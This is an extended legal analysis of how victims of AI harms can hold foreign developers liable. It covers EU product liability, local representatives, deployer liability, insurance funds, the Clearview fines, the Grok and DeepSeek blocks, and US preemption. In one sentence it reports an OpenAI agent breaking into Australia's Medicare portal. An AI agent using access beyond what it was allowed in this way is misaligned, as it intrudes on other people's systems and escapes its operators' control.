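Legislators have less reason to worry about burdens on people who cannot vote them out. Engineers in San Francisco cannot vote in Vienna or New York, and neither can chatbot users in Ohio, who may get a more expensive or more limited service if a developer applies New York's rules everywhere. In *Ross*, Justice Kavanaugh warned that states could use access to their markets to impose their moral views on one another, for instance by banning the sale of fruit picked by immigrants without legal status.

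The usual answer is that the company chose to do business there. A developer that sells subscriptions in New York can read the state's laws first, and it can leave if they cost too much. Local voters would then lose the service, which gives their legislators some reason to be careful. Companies can also influence the law without a vote, for example by lobbying. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending about €151 million a year lobbying the EU.

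Alder Creek's residents have no vote in California either. If only the developer's home state could regulate it, they would suffer the injuries while living under safety rules made by other people's representatives. The company can also avoid a law it dislikes more easily than patients can, because it can withdraw its product, while patients may not know which model their clinic uses.

The case for binding a distant developer is weaker when the developer did not really choose the place. Someone else may have downloaded the model's weights and taken them there, or a customer may have sent the model's output abroad without telling the developer. The GDPR's offering test avoids this problem by requiring a company to target people in the EU. The AI Act's output test, read literally, has no such requirement. EU courts would make it fairer by following the Act's preamble and asking whether the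 company intended the output to be used in the EU.

A developer's choice to do business in a place cannot be the only basis for applying that place's law. OpenAI did not decide to do business with Services Australia when its agent broke into the Medicare portal. Countries have long applied their criminal law to people abroad who cause damage inside their borders. A company that gives an agent internet access can also foresee that the agent may reach a server in another country.

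## Who can be made to answer locally for a developer abroad?

If Alder Creek were in Austria, EU law might bind the foreign developer, but the patients would still have to pursue a company that may have nobody in Europe. Lawmakers can help by letting patients claim from a local business, which would then have to recover the money from the developer abroad.

American courts long ago held shops and dealers responsible for defective products made by others. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), California's highest court let a driver whose new car had crashed sue the dealer as well as Ford, without proving that the dealer was careless. One reason was that the retailer may be the only company in the supply chain that an injured buyer can reach. This protection depends on whether the local company can pay. The worker in *Nicastro* could not sue the English manufacturer in New Jersey, where he lived,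 and the Ohio distributor had gone bankrupt.

### The European Union's chain of liability

Article 8 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lists the businesses that must compensate people injured by defective products. Victims do not have to prove carelessness.

The manufacturer is always liable. If it is outside the EU, victims can also claim from either the importer or an authorised representative, someone in the EU whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing to perform certain tasks. They can claim from a fulfilment service provider, a business that stores, packs or dispatches goods for others, only if there is no importer or authorised representative.

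If victims cannot identify any of these businesses in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. The same rule applies to an online marketplace, but only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product.

American courts disagree about whether online marketplaces are liable for products that foreign companies sell through them. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery whose Hong Kong seller never came to court. The next year, Texas's highest court held that Amazon was not the seller of a remote control supplied from China.

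Suppose the Austrian patients used a chatbot on the foreign developer's own website. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product even when it runs in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers, so the developer is liable for a defect. But nobody imported, stored or posted the chatbot, and no distributor supplied it. Unless the developer has a European subsidiary or representative, the patients may therefore have nobody in the EU to claim from, even though EUbusiness describes the Directive as ensuring that there is "always an economic operator within the EU" for that purpose.

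The largest developers often have a company in the EU. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT to EU consumers through its Irish company, and a court could treat that company as the importer. Patients who downloaded a smaller developer's app could ask the app store to name a responsible company in the EU. On the Directive's wording, naming the developer abroad would not be enough. But the store could reply that its page showed the developer's name, so an average consumer would not have thought the store was the supplier.

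The developer could also argue that wrong advice is not a defective product, because the preamble excludes information. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product.

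The patients can answer that the column's author wrote the advice and the newspaper only carried it, while a chatbot generates its answers itself. The preamble also says that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. This is the stronger argument, because the Directive expressly covers AI systems, many of which produce only information. No court has yet decided this.

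A chatbot launched before 9 December 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, which does not clearly cover software. It comes under the new rules if the developer substantially modifies it, for example through a major update.

The patients are better placed if they used the clinic's chatbot and the clinic company is Austrian. A company that builds a product, or puts its own name on someone else's, counts as the manufacturer. The clinic company would probably also be liable for a defect in the foreign model, because it built the model into its product. The patients could claim the whole sum from the clinic company, and no contract could take that right away. They could also claim from the developer as the maker of a defective component, unless the developer proved that the clinic company's design or instructions had caused the defect.

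This is generous to patients but hard on small companies. If the developer had published its model as free, open-source software outside commercial activity, the Directive would not cover the developer, and the clinic company would have to pay alone. It is uncertain whether a large company that gives away a model to promote its other business is acting outside commercial activity.

The Directive does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of these claims, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Victims of these harms must rely on national law or on other EU laws such as the GDPR, which may not give them a local company to sue.

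### Representatives

A government can require a foreign company to appoint someone local before it does business in the country. Most laws that require this do not make that person pay what the company owes its victims.

| Law | Who must appoint a representative | Does the representative have to compensate victims? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 27 | Most companies with no EU establishment that target or monitor people there | No |
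| EU AI Act, Article 54 | Non-EU developers of general-purpose models, except less powerful open-source ones | Not under the Act, but possibly under the Product Liability Directive |
| EU AI Act, Article 22 | Non-EU providers of high-risk AI systems, once the postponed rules apply | Not under the Act, but possibly under the Product Liability Directive |
| South Korea's AI law | Large foreign AI companies with no office there | No |
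| US AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Foreign AI developers | No |

Under the GDPR, a representative deals with regulators and with people who have questions about their data. The Dutch regulator fined the website Locatefamily.com €525,000 in 2021 for not having one. That year, a man in England sued the local representative of an American company that had compiled a profile of him. The High Court struck out his claim because a representative is not liable for the company's breaches. The EU's data protection regulators take the same view.

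Few people would agree to represent a developer if they had to pay for its mistakes. But a representative could charge for that risk or demand insurance, and the fee or premium would then reflect how safe the developer was.

The Product Liability Directive may make a foreign AI developer's local representative liable for harm the developer's product causes. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, the representative keeps the developer's technical documents and answers questions from the AI Office. It must resign, and tell the AI Office why, if it believes the developer is breaking the rules. The Directive defines an authorised representative broadly enough to include it, so Austrian patients might be able to claim compensation from a firm hired only for these tasks, though no court has tested this. A developer could respond by appointing a company with almost no money, since the AI Act does not require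 the representative to be able to pay a judgment.

South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, instead treats the foreign company as the offender if its local agent fails in its duties. The maximum fine for not appointing an agent is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is too small to deter a large developer.

An agent can still be useful to a regulator. In early 2025 South Korea's privacy authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its handling of personal data. DeepSeek appointed a local agent, admitted that it had partly neglected Korean law, and suspended new downloads of its app. The regulator won these concessions within weeks, though the prospect of losing Korean users probably influenced DeepSeek more than having an agent did.

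The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill, would require foreign developers to appoint an agent for service of process, someone who can receive legal papers for them. Claimants could then avoid sending the papers through a foreign government, which can take months. A foreign developer without an agent could not release its AI systems in the United States, and the US attorney general could ask a court to stop it from doing so.

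The bill would also let victims bring a federal claim, so Alder Creek's patients could use the federal rule that counts a foreign developer's contacts with the whole country. But the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and Dick Durbin, who introduced it with Josh Hawley, is leaving the Senate.

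### The business that uses the chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused him a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected that argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

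The decision does not bind other courts, and a case about a lost discount is much simpler than one about an overdose. But the reasoning fits the Alder Creek patients' situation, because the clinic company also put a chatbot on its own website and invited people to rely on it. Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or where that company was. In England, a claimant with a real case against a local company can also ask permission to add the foreign developer if it is a "necessary or proper party".

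The clinic company would then want to recover the award from the developer. Developers' standard terms for business customers often limit liability to what the customer paid in the previous year, and some require the customer to cover claims about its own product. If the clinic company paid $50,000 a year for the model and owed its patients $20 million, such a limit would let it recover at most 0.25% of the award. Small clinics usually cannot negotiate better terms, though a hospital chain might.

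Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could be liable in the developer's place if the court has no jurisdiction over the developer or the developer is insolvent. The deployer could then recover the damages and its legal costs from the developer. If the developer was in the case and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss a deployer that had neither substantially modified nor deliberately misused the system. A developer could not use contracts with deployers to limit its own liability unreasonably. The Act would also cover injuries that happened before it became law if the victims sued afterward.

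The bill's definition of a deployer is seriously flawed because it covers anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes. Read literally, it could make the dizzy driver in Alder Creek pay the cyclist in place of the foreign developer whose system's advice he had followed.

There is a good argument for making deployers liable. Unlike its patients, the clinic company chose the model and could have tested its medical answers or refused a supplier that would not share the risk. But Okoro and Radeljić point out that trade secrets, security concerns or weak contractual rights may prevent customers from getting full information from an AI supplier. Liability is therefore fairest for the things a deployer controls, such as the instructions it gives the model and the decision to use it for medical advice.

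American law has not settled how to divide responsibility. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks want developers to be financially responsible under existing law, but that there are few precedents for harm by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

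None of this helps patients who used the developer's own app, because no local business stood in between.

### Insurance and compensation funds

European motor insurance shows how victims can collect from someone in their own country. When a foreign car causes a crash, a bureau run by local insurers can settle the claim and then recover the cost from the driver's insurer abroad, so the victim does not have to sue in another country. The system works because drivers must have insurance and the bureaus have agreed to reimburse one another. Neither arrangement exists for AI.

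Tran compares AI with nuclear power, where the potential losses are too large for ordinary insurance. The Paris Convention, a treaty among mostly European countries, makes a reactor's operator liable without proof of fault. It requires at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, then €500 million from the operator's country and €300 million from the member states together. Victims have one defendant and know that money is available.

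The treaty is less helpful to people in other countries, because it sends claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. For a chatbot, that could mean the country where its servers produced the answer, and Alder Creek's patients would then have to sue in the developer's home courts. A similar scheme for AI would need to define the accident as the injury itself.

Vaccine compensation schemes can pay injured people without a defendant. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization and its partners ran a fund that paid people in poorer countries who suffered serious vaccine side effects. Claimants did not have to prove that anyone was at fault, and Tran notes that the scheme covered people in conflict zones and places with weak courts. Many countries that import AI also have weak courts.

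Tran sees several obstacles to copying these models. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. Doctors can list the known side effects of a vaccine, but a chatbot can do harm in too many ways to list. A nuclear operator is large and easy to identify, while the company closest to an AI injury may be a start-up that could not pay the damages. Compulsory insurance at nuclear levels could exclude poorer countries. Rivalry between the United States and China makes an international agreement harder.

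Tran also objects to using public money. Vaccines and energy have wide public benefits, but AI developers mostly pursue profit, so a state-backed fund could leave taxpayers with the losses. A levy would answer much of this objection. The United States funds its compensation scheme for routine vaccines with a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented. A levy of 10 cents a month on 50 million AI subscriptions would raise $60 million a year, enough for three cases the size of Alder Creek's.

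A single country could start such a fund without waiting for a treaty. The Product Liability Directive lets EU members compensate victims through a fund, preferably one that doesn't use public money, when no company is liable or the liable company can't pay.

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes the industry as pulling back from AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general business policies, so the clinic company's own policy might not cover the overdoses. If insurers refuse cover, a duty to insure would keep small developers out of the market and leave only the few that can cover their own losses.

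Two proposals try to solve this. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the US government should make insurers estimate the cost of severe AI accidents, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer that the leading AI companies would own together. Because each company's money would be at stake, the insurer could enforce safety standards and review its members' accidents. Alder Creek's patients would benefit most if the law also let them claim directly from that insurer.

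## Can a foreign fine or judgment be collected?

If no local business, insurer or fund can pay, whoever wins against a foreign developer has to collect from the developer itself. European privacy regulators have been trying to collect from Clearview AI, an American company, since 2022. They have fined it more than €100 million in total, and it does not appear to have paid any of that.

### The Clearview fines

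Clearview, based in New York, copies photographs of faces from social networks, news sites and other public web pages. Its software converts each face into numbers that describe its features. A police officer can upload a picture of an unknown person, and the system finds similar faces and shows where on the web each picture appeared. The Library of Congress's *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) put the database at more than 30 billion photos. A year later, the privacy group noyb wrote that Clearview claimed to have more than 60 billion.

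Clearview says European law does not apply to it. *Clearview fined again in France for failing to comply with privacy orders* (Lomas, 2023) quotes a company statement saying it had no place of business and no customers in the EU. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece, the Netherlands and Britain disagreed, mainly because they considered that Clearview monitored people's behaviour, which can bring a foreign company under the GDPR. A Clearview search gathers pictures of a person from different times and places, with links that may reveal their job, friends or travels. Italy's regulator also found that Clearview offered services to people in the EU, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

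| Regulator | Date of decision | Fine | Main orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and erase data on people in Italy |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Stop collecting and delete data on UK residents |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Greece |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting without a legal basis and delete data on people in France |
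| France | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million | None (a penalty for ignoring the 2022 order) |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | End the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more |

Italy also ordered Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reported in *Facial recognition* (2022). Two years later, Clearview still had none, according to the EDPB's summary of the Dutch decision. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech overview of the cases, reports that the lack of a representative made it hard even to deliver the decisions, and that Greece failed to deliver its own. In April 2025, an Italian commissioner was still working with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, to formally notify Clearview of the 2022 fine, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview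 AI*.

The French regulator told Lomas in May 2023 that Clearview had paid nothing. The Dutch fine became final because Clearview did not object to it, but the company's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the decision "unenforceable" (Claims Journal, *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog*, 2024).

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has contested a fine. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator had no power over the company, because Clearview served only police and security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and their contractors (summarized in DLA Piper, *ICO v Clearview*, 2025). The tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was connected with monitoring people in Britain, but held that the GDPR did not cover such services to foreign states.

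The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that a private company does not escape the law by selling to foreign governments, according to *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a statement by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator. It also held that monitoring does not require actively watching a person, and that a company's data handling can be related to its customers' monitoring, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* explains. It sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law.

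Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case over three days in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The company argues that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). More than four years after the fine, British judges were still considering whether the regulator could impose it. Even if the regulator wins, it will have to find a way to collect the fine.

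### Pursuing the executives

When the Dutch regulator announced its fine in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) reported that the regulator was considering this in case the fines proved impossible to collect. Under this theory, directors are responsible for a violation if they know about it, could stop it and choose not to.

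Austria's data protection regulator found in May 2023 that Clearview had broken the GDPR, but did not fine it. On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Austrian law makes some deliberate misuse of personal data a crime, and prosecutors can use criminal procedures that work across the EU. Executives who travelled to Europe could face arrest.

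A complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and they would have to prove intent. Austria's maximum sentence for the offence is one year, while American extradition treaties typically require an offence punishable by more than a year, so executives who stayed in the United States would probably be safe from extradition. The threat would be more serious for the head of a large AI company with staff and customers to visit in Europe.

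### What Clearview gave up in American courts

Clearview could not ignore courts in its own country. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue companies that scan their faces without consent, for $1,000 per careless violation and $5,000 per deliberate or reckless one. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under that law. In a May 2022 settlement, the company agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses nationwide and not to sell access to police or other public bodies in Illinois for five years.

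A class action combining suits from across the country led to a second settlement in June 2024. Lawyers estimated it could be worth more than $50 million, and Clearview did not admit liability, according to ABC News' *Clearview AI fined $33.7 million by Dutch data protection watchdog*.

Clearview could not afford to pay that much in cash, so it gave the class a claim to 23% of its value, or about $52 million at a valuation of $225 million. The class would be paid if Clearview was bought or went public, though a court-appointed official could choose a share of its revenue instead. A federal judge approved the deal in March 2025, over objections from more than 20 state attorneys general. Awkwardly, the people in the photographs gain more if the business that copied their faces does well. But they have a claim that an American court will enforce, which none of the European regulators has.

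### Whose judgments American courts enforce

US states must honour one another's civil judgments even when the enforcing court dislikes the law behind them. In *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), the Supreme Court made Mississippi enforce a Missouri judgment for a debt from speculation on cotton prices, although the parties had made the deal in Mississippi, where it was illegal.

Courts make an exception for money meant as punishment. Under *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a court asks whether the judgment punishes an offence against the public or compensates a private person. Nevada's highest court relied on this distinction in 2011 when it refused to collect civil penalties that the city of Oakland had won in California against a billboard company. A developer could raise the same objection if Kentucky tried to collect its consumer-law penalties in another state. Kentucky could still collect from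 the developer's property or earnings in Kentucky.

The US Constitution does not require American courts to enforce foreign judgments, and neither does any general federal statute or treaty in force, so state law decides. Most states have adopted one of two model statutes. California's version covers final judgments for a sum of money, but excludes those for taxes, fines or other penalties. A California court would therefore not collect a fine like those imposed on Clearview, but would normally enforce an award of damages.

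Suppose Alder Creek were in Austria and the patients won €20 million there from a Californian developer with no property in Europe. A California court asked to enforce the judgment would not retry the case about the wrong doses. It would have to refuse enforcement if Austria lacked impartial courts or if the Austrian court had no power over the developer, and it could refuse for other reasons, such as fraud or a failure to notify the developer in time.

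The developer would probably object that the Austrian court lacked jurisdiction. If it had sold subscriptions in Austria, this objection would probably fail. If it had only published its model's weights, the Austrian court might have relied solely on the place of the injury, which is not enough by American standards. A developer that defends the merits of the case in Austria gives up this objection, so a company with no European assets has a reason not to appear there.

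Whether a foreign award can be collected in the US can depend on who receives the money. A French court ordered a San Francisco art publisher to pay €2 million to the owner of the copyright in photographs of Picasso's work, because the publisher had disobeyed an earlier order. The payment was an *astreinte*, a sum French courts use to pressure people who ignore their orders. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a US federal appeals court held that it was not a penalty under California's statute, because it compensated a private person. France's extra €5.2 million charge against Clearview was also for disobedience, but it was owed to the state.

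The United States signed the 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments in 2022 but has not ratified it, and ratifying it would help only in some cases. The convention excludes defamation and privacy. For physical injuries, its main rule covers a judgment only if the act that directly caused the harm happened in the country whose court issued it. A developer could argue that this act was designing the chatbot, which happened in San Francisco.

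Collection is much easier between EU countries, which enforce one another's civil judgments almost automatically. The Austrian patients could enforce a judgment against OpenAI's Irish company directly in Ireland. Regulators' fines take longer to collect, even in Ireland. Ireland's privacy regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, because a court must confirm each fine first, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). But Google, Meta and TikTok have large businesses in Ireland, so they can delay payment far more easily than avoid it.

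American victims trying to collect from a Chinese developer would depend on Chinese courts, which generally enforce a foreign judgment only under a treaty or if the other country would enforce a Chinese one. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment, the first American judgment that a Chinese court had enforced on the basis of reciprocity.

### False statements and worldwide orders

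A person defamed by a chatbot faces an additional obstacle to enforcing a foreign judgment in the United States. Congress passed the SPEECH Act in 2010, after a Saudi businessman won a libel case in England in the 2000s against Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American author whose book had sold 23 copies there. The act bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless either the foreign court's law protected speech at least as well as American law does or the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. The foreign court must also have had jurisdiction by American standards.

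In 2013, the first appeals court to apply the Act refused to enforce a judgment of about C$427,000 that a Nova Scotia couple had won against a Mississippi blogger.

The Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to a bribery scandal would have struggled to enforce a judgment against OpenAI in California. In the United States, public officials must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk, a test that is hard to apply when no employee read the statement. A private person such as Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, would usually need to show only carelessness. The Act's definition of defamation also covers similar claims about false and damaging statements, so calling the claim a privacy case might not avoid the Act.

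American law is already difficult for such claimants. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The judge did so partly because OpenAI had warned that its answers could be wrong and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. But the SPEECH Act restricts only American courts, so a claimant can still collect from money the developer has in Australia or Norway.

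Some claimants want a foreign company to act rather than pay. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor of passing off Equustek's products as its own. The distributor left the province and ignored court orders, so the court told Google to remove the distributor's websites from search results worldwide. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order 7–2, reasoning that removing the sites only from Google's Canadian version would not stop the harm.

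Google then went to a federal court in California, which blocked enforcement of the order in the United States because Section 230 also protects search engines. Equustek did not defend that case. In 2018 a British Columbia judge refused to change the original order, noting that American law did not forbid Google from obeying it. Google could therefore be punished in Canada for disobeying, but American courts would not help enforce the order. An order telling a developer to change its model worldwide could end in the same stalemate.

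### Blocking Grok

Governments can avoid foreign courts altogether by blocking a service or seizing money at home.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day. Malaysian officials said X had relied too much on users to report abuse.

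X had already limited image generation on the network to paying users. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and would block the generation of such images where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. After X described its new safeguards in a letter, Indonesia restored access on 1 February and warned that it would block Grok again if the abuse returned.

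The blocks were only part of the reason for the changes. Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general was also investigating. The changes were also incomplete, and journalists who tested Grok after the announcement could still get sexualized images of people who had not agreed to them.

Users easily got round the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, or a small change to their phone's internet settings. Grok also kept replying on X, which neither country had blocked. But a block can lose a company subscribers and bring it bad publicity without stopping every user. It is least effective against determined abusers, who are the most likely to install a VPN.

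### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025 Italy's Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek's two Chinese companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the answer completely inadequate and ordered them to immediately stop handling Italian users' data.

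When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, suspended ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI made changes and returned within a month. By contrast, the Garante's order against DeepSeek had no end date. In South Korea, where DeepSeek cooperated, new downloads resumed after about two months.

Italians who had already installed DeepSeek's app could still use it, and many could still reach the website. Anyone can also download DeepSeek's model weights, and American firms run copies on their own computers, so an order about DeepSeek's app does not affect those versions. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek, which had denied doing business in Italy, promised clearer warnings in Italian.

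To measure how a block affects users, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers in Italy and other European countries while ChatGPT was suspended in Italy in 2023. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for VPNs rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. This suggests that skilled users adapt within days, although less technical users, such as Alder Creek's patients, might not.

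### Taking money inside the country

Brazil enforced its orders against X by blocking the site and seizing money. In August 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block X, which had refused to remove accounts or name a legal representative in the country. He threatened to fine anyone who used a VPN to reach the site 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet service that X's owner, Elon Musk, controls through another company, and had about 18 million reais transferred from X's and Starlink's accounts to the treasury. X appointed a representative, paid its remaining fines and came back on 8 October, after 39 days.

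Using one company's money to pay another's fine is hard to defend when they have different shareholders. A less drastic method is to seize what local customers owe the developer. If 100,000 Austrians paid a developer €20 a month, a court that could seize those payments would collect €24 million a year, enough for the Austrian patients' award. But if the clinic company's $50,000 a year were the developer's only local income, paying $20 million would take 400 years. This method collects nothing from Clearview because it has no known customers in the EU. The Dutch regulator could only warn Dutch organizations not to become customers.

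### Pressure from Washington

In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies. Canada gave up its tax on large technology companies that June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In July the United States put an extra 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing Moraes's orders to American companies and the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. It also imposed financial sanctions on Moraes, which it lifted in December. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law used for the Brazilian tariff does not authorize tariffs, but a president can use other trade laws for the same purpose.

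In December 2025 the State Department also announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which published its estimate of Grok's images a few weeks later.

In August 2025 the chairman of the FTC warned technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy foreign laws could be illegal. Italy had earlier sought the FTC's help against Clearview.

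Despite the threats, the EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 under its law on online platforms and opened an investigation into Grok the following month. A smaller country that depends more on American trade would take a greater risk by doing the same.

Companies have also sued foreign regulators in the United States. In February 2025 the video site Rumble and Trump's media company asked a federal judge in Florida to block Moraes's orders. The judge refused because nobody had yet properly served the orders or tried to enforce them in the United States. In August the message board 4chan sued Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, in Washington. Ofcom replied that American law generally protects foreign public bodies from lawsuits, and later fined 4chan £20,000.

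These suits have changed little so far, since American courts would not collect a foreign regulator's fine anyway. These measures have not targeted injured people seeking compensation, and the SPEECH Act would not normally apply to a damages award that Austrian patients took to California.

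## Can a national government take the local power away?

Alder Creek's patients could still lose if Congress barred their kind of claim, even if they had a willing court, a favourable state law and a developer with money. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute overrides, or preempts, any state law that conflicts with it. Congress has debated since 2025 whether to preempt state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump tried to achieve part of this by executive order.

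### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can preempt state law expressly, by stating in a statute which state rules it overrides. Courts can also infer two kinds of preemption. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state crime of failing to carry immigration papers, because Congress had taken over the registration of foreigners. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state's rule would defeat the purpose of the federal one.

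Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so a developer can hardly argue today that federal law leaves no room for state law. But older cases about medicines and cars show what could happen to injury suits if Congress passed a general AI safety law.

Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. She argued that the label should have warned against that method of injection, and the manufacturer replied that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label. The Supreme Court let her keep her award in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), finding that the company could have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law and that Congress had not meant drug approval to end injury suits.

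The Court had ruled the other way a year earlier in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which concerned a catheter that burst inside a patient's artery. The federal statute on medical devices forbids states from adding their own "requirements", and the Court held that a duty of care enforced through damages is a requirement. *Riegel* would probably bar most of the patients' claims against the maker of the Alder Creek chatbot if the chatbot had gone through the FDA's full approval process for devices, but a general-purpose chatbot has not gone through that process.

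Congress can add a savings clause to preserve state claims, but courts do not always treat it as decisive. The federal car safety statute preserved common-law claims such as negligence, which are based on rules that judges have developed. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still stopped a driver from suing over the lack of an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices and the suit would have taken that choice away.

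A president cannot override state law by order alone. In 2005 President George W. Bush directed state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that Texas did not have to obey, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given the president that power.

Federal agencies can preempt state law, but only within the authority Congress has given them. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had exceeded that authority. The FCC had given up most of its authority over broadband and then tried to stop every state from making its own rules for internet providers.

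### Section 230

Congress has already preempted some state claims against online companies through Section 230, passed in 1996. Under that law, courts may not treat a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and states may not impose liability inconsistent with that rule. A person defamed in a social media post can therefore sue whoever wrote it but usually not the platform. Congress did not create another claim against the platform to replace the one it blocked.

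Section 230 is a poor fit for a chatbot that writes its own answers, because it protects against liability only for information from "another" provider. Anyone responsible even in part for creating the information counts as its provider. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover the output of generative AI.

Judges have had few chances to decide the point, partly because chatbot companies have often relied on other defences. Character Technologies asked the Florida judge in *Garcia* to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. But OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defences when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it in California.

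The defence is more plausible when a chatbot searches the web and repeats a passage word for word. If the wrong dose in Alder Creek came from a health website that the chatbot quoted, the developer could argue that the website provided it. The clinic company might similarly argue that the developer's model provided it. The patients could answer that the clinic company wrote the chatbot's instructions and presented its answers as the clinic's own.

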